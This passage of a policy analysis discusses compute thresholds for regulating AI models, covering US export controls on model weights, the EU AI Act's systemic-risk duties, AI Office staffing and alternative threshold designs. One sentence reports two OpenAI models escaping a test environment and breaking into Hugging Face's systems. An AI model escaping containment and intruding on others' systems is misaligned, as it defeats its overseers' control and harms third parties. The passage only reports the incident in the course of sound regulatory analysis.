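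Anyone trying to stop this in court would have had difficulty. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. It left open whether they could review a general policy so extreme that it amounted to abandoning the agency's legal duties. BIS's blanket instruction looks more like such a policy than like a decision about one company. But that possible exception would have helped little, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from the usual law on judicial review and never required it to control model weights. A challenger would also have had to show that it was harmed because somebody else could export freely.

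BIS's withdrawal of the control is defensible. The outgoing administration had imposed a worldwide licence requirement in its final week, without prior public comment, and the next administration thought the policy was wrong. If BIS had needed an act of Congress to undo it, exporters might have had to comply for years with a rule that the government no longer supported. The power to change rules without Congress also lets BIS correct a badly chosen threshold quickly, as it did when Nvidia designed chips to stay within the 2022 limits.

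The way BIS withdrew the control is harder to defend than the decision to withdraw it. In May 2025, BIS could have issued a short interim final rule, without prior comment, that deleted ECCN 4E091 or postponed its compliance date. Exporters would then have known what the law was, and Congress would have received a rule to vote on. BIS could also have kept the control on weights while repealing the restrictions on chips, since the two were in separate parts of the regulations. A later administration could restore the control by interim final rule, with only a few days' notice to the companies whose models it covered.

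## Lighter duties for many models or full duties for few

As a fixed threshold covers more models, the regulator runs short of staff and more companies have to pay for compliance. Kumar and Manning suggest that governments can either keep all the models in scope, with lighter requirements for the less risky ones and more staff, or exclude some models from the rules. Hiring eases the staff shortage but doesn't reduce companies' compliance costs. Excluding models eases both problems, but the regulator then learns less about those models and has less power over their providers.

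### What the Commission can lighten without a new law

The Commission cannot waive the systemic-risk duties in Article 55, which makes no exception for small companies or for models just above 10^25 FLOP. But the article gives little detail on how much testing is enough. That detail is in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted for the Commission. Companies can follow the Code to demonstrate compliance, although doing so is not conclusive proof.

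In the safety and security part of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) want the detail of a company's documents and reports to be proportionate to the risk, and they do not ask it to repeat an assessment that still holds. Their concessions to smaller companies mainly concern management. Under the Code, a large company should have a board committee oversee systemic risk, while a smaller one can give the job to a single board member. A start-up with a model just above the threshold still has to assess the model fully before release, and to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that the model was involved.

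The Code offers a bigger concession for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" when compared with one that has already been through the full process. The provider does not have to update its report on such a model every six months or publish a summary of the report. It can also skip the independent outside evaluation that the Code otherwise requires, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Campos's *The EU Code of Practice* gives the example of a company that trains a large, a medium and a small model together. If the company can show that the large model is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has very little extra to do for them.

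This could save a lot of work. The 33 models above 10^25 FLOP on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list came from 12 developers. If each developer fully assessed only its strongest model and the rest qualified for the concession, there would be 12 full assessments instead of 33. At the same ratio, the 77 models in Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026 would need 28 full assessments, and the 165 in 2028 would need 60.

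Most of the savings would go to the companies that need them least. To claim the concession, a provider compares its model with another on test scores and features such as architecture, and it usually knows enough only about its own models to do this. Google can compare a new small model with its flagship, but a newcomer with only one model would need another company's, and might be able to use an open-weight one. Heim and Koessler expected newcomers to find the duties hardest to bear.

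The concession also depends on how strict the comparison is. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, objected to a draft under which a modified model would qualify only if it did not beat the original on any leading test of general capability. The submission proposed that a model should qualify if it did not beat the original in most categories of test, and listed six, including software engineering and autonomy. A model could then be much better than the original at both of these, the skills that matter most for cyberattacks, and still qualify.

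The Code also exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This exemption resembles BIS's comparison with open-weight models and reduces the duties on older models without any decision by the Commission.

Besides the Code, the Commission can amend the annexes that list what providers must document. Annex XI includes training compute, energy use and, for systemic-risk models, evaluation results. The Commission could, for example, require less documentation for models below 10^26 FLOP. But this would require a delegated act, as a new threshold would, and it would reduce providers' paperwork but not their testing.

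Setting enforcement priorities would be quicker. The chairs and vice-chairs of the groups that drafted the Code's safety part recommended this in July 2025, in a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. They want the Commission to say that it interprets the systemic-risk duties as applying only to risks specific to the most advanced capabilities.

The AI Office's first formal requests for information suggest that it already works this way. A law-firm commentary on Mondaq dates them to 29 August 2026, five days later than Mätzler does. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, and reportedly went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set, on copyright and summaries of training data, went to more than 30 companies. Most companies that received a request therefore had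 to answer only for their basic duties.

But priorities do not change anyone's legal duties. A company that the AI Office ignores in 2027 could still face a fine later for duties it neglected that year. Businesses that build on its model can also complain to the Office, which may investigate if the complaint is well supported. American exporters faced a similar risk while BIS left its control on model weights unenforced.

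The Code also has limits. Meta has not signed it (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*), so Meta has to show its compliance some other way. The chairs suggested reviewing the Code about every two years, which is slow compared with the growth of training runs.

### How BIS could have graded its control

BIS had more freedom to vary the burden. It could have kept every closed-weight model above 10^26 operations in ECCN 4E091 and created a licence exception for those below 10^27, provided the exporter notified BIS and stored the weights securely. BIS would then have known about exports of the models between the two thresholds without having to decide on each one. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, 24 models exceed 10^26 operations at the end of 2026, 47 at the end of 2027 and 81 at the end of 2028, compared with 2, 10 and 27 above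 10^27.

The exception BIS wrote did not depend on how dangerous the model was, although the Export Control Reform Act did not prevent BIS from adding such a condition. The Commission, by contrast, cannot exempt a group of systemic-risk models from testing on condition that their providers submit a notice.

### What compliance costs

There appears to be no sound public estimate of what the systemic-risk duties cost a company. The Commission published its impact assessment for the AI Act in 2021, before legislators added the rules on general-purpose models. BIS's estimate for its 2024 reporting proposal covered only the time needed to answer questions.

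An invented figure can illustrate why the threshold matters to smaller developers. If the duties cost $1 million per model, they would add about 14% to the $7 million that Heim and Koessler estimate for a training run of 10^25 FLOP, but only 1.4% to the cost of a run of 10^26 FLOP. Real costs would vary by model, since a more capable one needs more tests and stronger security, and companies do some of this work anyway. But part of the cost, such as writing a safety framework, is probably similar for large and small developers. The claim that the burden is excessive is plausible but will remain unproven until somebody collects real figures.

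### How far the AI Office's staff would stretch

Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before the Commission's enforcement powers began. Two days later, Soares cited a Commission official who gave slightly different figures: 38 people in the AI safety team, 34 in regulation and compliance, and 145 in the whole Office. The table divides Kumar and Manning's median forecasts by 36 and by 100, the size the chairs recommended for the safety unit.

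| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP per person, 36 staff | Models above 10^25 FLOP per person, 100 staff | Models above 10^26 FLOP per person, 36 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 2027 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 2028 | 4.6 | 1.7 | 2.3 |

These ratios overstate the workload in some respects. Providers test their own models, and the Office mostly checks the results. When a provider's information is insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do it. Much of the work on a model comes when it is new. The forecast has 48 models crossing 10^25 FLOP in 2028, so a unit of 36 people who did nothing else could spend nine months of one person's time on each.

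Providers also have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, which include nearly all of the 33 on Epoch AI's list. Without those 33, the forecast for the end of 2026 falls from 77 models to about 44, or 1.2 per person. The Commission therefore has a practical reason to settle the threshold before August 2027, when models as old as GPT-4 will come under the full duties if companies still offer them.

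The ratios are too optimistic in other respects. Not everyone in the unit can test a model for cyberattack skills or knowledge of pathogens, and a single serious incident may occupy several people for weeks. There may also be more models than the ratios assume, because Epoch's records leave out many ordinary ones. When Kumar and Manning made a large correction for this, their median for the end of 2028 rose from 165 models to 359, or 10 per person. Projections by Erben and colleagues are even less certain, ranging from 25 models to 2,007 for dates between August 2025 and August 2026.

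If the median forecast is roughly right, hiring could solve the regulator's half of the problem. The evaluation unit would need about 77 people at the end of 2028 to have the same ratio as at the end of 2026. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office, subject to the 2027 budget. If the unit got them all, which is unlikely, it would have 74 people. Growing from 36 people to 100 would cost about €13 million a year, assuming €200,000 per person, which is roughly the price of two training runs of 10^25 FLOP.

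Finding the people may be harder than finding the money. The chairs say the Commission should copy the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, by approaching leading researchers directly, paying them much more than is usual in government and hiring quickly. The chairs also think the AI Office needs a separate group to follow new developments, because its existing staff constantly face urgent deadlines.

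### Which models a threshold of 10^26 would release

If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026, the number of covered models would fall from 77 to 24 in the median forecast. Some of the 53 models no longer covered would be out of date, such as GPT-4 and Inflection-2. Others would be new models of moderate size, which may be far more capable than the largest models of 2023 because training methods have improved.

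If the Commission raises the threshold, it might also exempt some of the leading models by mistake. In July 2025, the chairs named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market. According to Epoch AI's figures, Claude 4 Opus may have been trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, and the training compute of the other two was unknown, so a threshold of 10^26 could have missed all three. The industry submission had asked for this threshold, if possible before the duties started that August. The largest models probably use more compute now, but outsiders still know of very few above 10^26. Before changing the threshold, the Commission should use its power to request information and find out which models would still be covered.

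It is hard to say whether any of the 53 would be dangerous. An old open-weight model such as Llama 3.1 405B is as capable as it was in 2024, but thousands of people already have copies, so new duties for Meta would achieve little. The newer models of moderate size are a greater concern, especially if their developers trained them on larger models' answers or gave them a particular skill, such as finding software flaws.

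Once a model is released from the full duties, its provider no longer has to report serious incidents to the AI Office. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) point out in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* that providers of ordinary general-purpose models have no comparable duty. If criminals used one of the 53 models to break into a hospital's computers, the model's provider would not have to tell the Office what it knew about the attack until the Office asked.

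The Commission would also lose early warning. Erben and colleagues recommend that companies notify the Commission when they commit computing power to a large training run, usually a few weeks before the run starts. The run typically takes two to six months, so the Commission can learn of a systemic-risk model several months before anyone can use it. The Commission might not hear of a model below the threshold until the company releases it. It could still ask for the model's documentation, which must include the training compute, and designate the model individually.

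### The case for raising the threshold

The chairs who wrote the safety part of the Code want it to apply to few companies. They assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have the systemic-risk duties, because the AI Act defines systemic risk by reference to the most advanced capabilities. The European Commission likewise describes this part as relevant only to a small number of providers. The chairs expect hundreds of models above 10^25 FLOP within a few years and want the Commission to update the threshold or find another way to narrow the scope. In the same statement, they ask for a much larger AI Office and better protection for whistleblowers, so they are unlikely to want weak rules.

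Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26. They argue that the present threshold covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and that a higher one would let the enforcement authority spend its limited time on the models most likely to show something new. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that has urged the Commission to use its powers early and firmly, told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. The incident that alarmed Brussels that month involved such models, when two OpenAI models, including the flagship Sol, escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face.

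However, the AI Office can concentrate on a few companies without exempting the others. It could study 24 reports closely and set the other 53 aside until something goes wrong. Touzet's advice is about how to use staff and doesn't require a higher threshold. The chairs' assumption of 5 to 15 providers also still held in mid-2025, when the models on Epoch AI's list came from 12 developers.

Writing a report costs a company money even if nobody reads it. If the AI Office rarely checks smaller providers, they will learn that the duties don't matter much, and those that comply anyway will bear costs that their competitors avoid. A regulator that doesn't intend to enforce a duty should normally remove it.

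### The case for holding or lowering it

The main argument against raising the threshold is that models need less and less compute to gain dangerous abilities. Meyers and colleagues, whose project had support from Amazon and Microsoft, among others, want the AI Office to reconsider compute thresholds. They expect compute to become a poor proxy for risk as developers get better at distillation, fine-tuning and building small specialised models. But if small models can be dangerous, a higher threshold will miss more of them, so their argument supports better measures of risk more than it supports a threshold of 10^26.

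Erben and colleagues describe two ways a high threshold could fail. Developers might stop training larger base models and instead improve existing ones through later training that takes little compute, so that models become more capable while their compute totals barely rise. Or training methods might improve faster than companies increase their compute, so that the best new models fall below the threshold. As far as they could tell in 2025, neither had happened. The Commission's rule that developers must count the compute used to generate training examples reduces the danger that later training goes unnoticed.

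The Code invokes the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific evidence about a serious risk is no reason to ignore it. Touzet similarly warns regulators not to neglect biological risks and loss of control just because no visible incident has occurred. For such risks, a model's age is not very reassuring. Software companies can fix a flaw within days of learning about it, but a country may need years to prepare better for an engineered disease.

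Lowering the threshold would be much harder to justify. If it had fallen since 2023 in step with threefold yearly gains in efficiency, it would probably cover hundreds of models by now. Erben and colleagues would lower it only as a last resort, after using other powers such as designating individual models. They also note that a lower threshold might need an extra condition, such as a release date, to exclude old models.

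Supporters of a higher threshold also rely on designation to catch efficient models that fall below it. This works only if the AI Office notices such a model in time, which is harder if its developer no longer has to announce it. The best compromise might be to require notification and incident reports from 10^25 FLOP and the other duties from 10^26. But the AI Act attaches all of these duties to the same classification, so the Commission cannot separate them by delegated act. It could only approximate the compromise, either by keeping the threshold at 10^25 and using the Code and its enforcement priorities to ask less of developers whose models are below 10^26, or by raising the threshold and regularly requesting compute figures and test results from developers whose models are no longer covered.

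Of these two, keeping 10^25 seems better while the AI Office is still learning what the covered models can do. A threshold that is too low wastes some money and staff time, but the Commission can correct it later, whereas with one that is too high, the Commission may not find out what it has missed. This argument will weaken as the number of covered models grows, and it would fail if reliable cost figures showed that the duties were driving small developers out of the European market.

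### Keeping the threshold close to the frontier

Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would limit the number of covered models only temporarily. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, about as many new models cross 10^26 FLOP in 2026 as come within a factor of ten of the largest training run. By 2028, the first group is more than twice as large as the second.

Under a frontier-relative threshold, the rules also stop covering old models as the largest training run grows. If the largest run grows 4.1-fold a year, a model that starts at the frontier will have a tenth of the largest run's compute after about 20 months. If new models are spread evenly across that range, they stay covered for about 10 months on average. With 15 new covered models a year, the AI Office would supervise about 12 at any time, with three staff for each. The drawback is that safety duties for a model could end while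 millions of people still use it.

Covering a dozen models would fit the advice of Erben and colleagues to aim for the 10 to 20 most advanced. They want the threshold to cover the models trained with the most compute, remain suitable until the next review and match the staff available. Because training compute roughly doubles every six months, a threshold that has to last until the next review must allow for that growth in advance. A threshold that started at 10^26 in January 2027 and kept pace would rise to 2 × 10^26 in July, 4 × 10^26 in January 2028 and 1.6 × 10^27 in January 2029. Kumar and Manning forecast 27 models above 10^27 at the end of 2028, so somewhat fewer would exceed 1.6 × 10^27.

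Erben and colleagues compare three ways to keep the threshold up to date. Linking it to the largest known training run would update it automatically, but would give companies a reason to manipulate it. If the threshold were one-tenth of the largest known run, and that run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A company that had secretly completed a run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP could announce it, raising the threshold to 2 × 10^26 FLOP and freeing its own smaller models from the duties. It could also keep the run secret so that competitors' models trained with 10^26 FLOP remained covered.

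They also worry that companies could not plan around a moving threshold. This seems less serious, because the threshold would normally only rise. A model designed to stay below it would remain below it, and other companies would at worst have prepared for duties that no longer applied to them. Kumar and Manning's version would reduce the uncertainty further by fixing the reference model at the start of each three-month period.

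Regular reviews would be more predictable, but companies might time their releases around them. Erben and colleagues recommend a review twice a year in their summary, but in the main text they lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, which could respond faster and would build up experience. They say reviews should consider how many models the threshold covers, what recent models can do and how much training methods have improved. They also want regulators to publish an expected range for future thresholds, so that developers can plan their training runs.

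The delegated-act procedure is too slow for such frequent reviews. Even a quick delegated act takes four to six months, so each new threshold would take effect around the time of the next review. The Commission could instead put several dated increases into one delegated act. Companies would know the thresholds years ahead, and Parliament and the Council could object to the whole schedule. But the schedule might be wrong. If the threshold started at one-tenth of the largest run and rose fourfold a year while the largest run grew only 2.5-fold, it would reach a quarter of the largest run after two years. The Commission would then have to amend the schedule or supervise fewer models than it had intended.

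A capability test would handle efficient models better than a compute threshold does. The industry submission proposes letting companies use one instead of the threshold, and the chairs suggest considering capabilities and a fast procedure for contesting the presumption. But someone has to run or check the tests. If the providers of all 53 models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP contested their classification, and each case took one person six months, the evaluation unit would be busy for about nine months. Tests are more practical for the few models below the threshold that look unusually strong, and user numbers can help decide which of these to test.

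### Regulating developers instead of models

Legislators could also attach duties to companies. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) and suggest that the rules might apply to companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research and development. Many risks depend on how a company behaves, such as how well it protects its models' weights or how it uses a model internally before release, and rules for individual models can miss this behavior.

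This approach would also end many disputes about counting compute. OpenAI, for example, would have to consider its small reasoning models along with its larger ones, even though the small ones are probably below 10^25 FLOP. A company could no longer avoid the duties for a distilled model by keeping that model's compute just below the threshold.

However, a rule based on spending or revenue would miss a small company that trains a very capable model cheaply. A large company might also try to move its research into a separate firm, unless the rule counted affiliated companies together. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 reserves its strictest duties for developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had, together with their affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue the year before. This spares small companies those duties,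 but it leaves out an efficient newcomer, whose model the EU could still designate as posing systemic risk.

The Commission cannot adopt a developer-based rule on its own, because the AI Act classifies models rather than developers. But under the Code, each company already needs only one safety framework for all its systemic-risk models, so its tenth model should take less work than its first. The AI Office could likewise assign a small team to each developer. The evaluation unit could have assigned three people to each of the 12 developers on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list.
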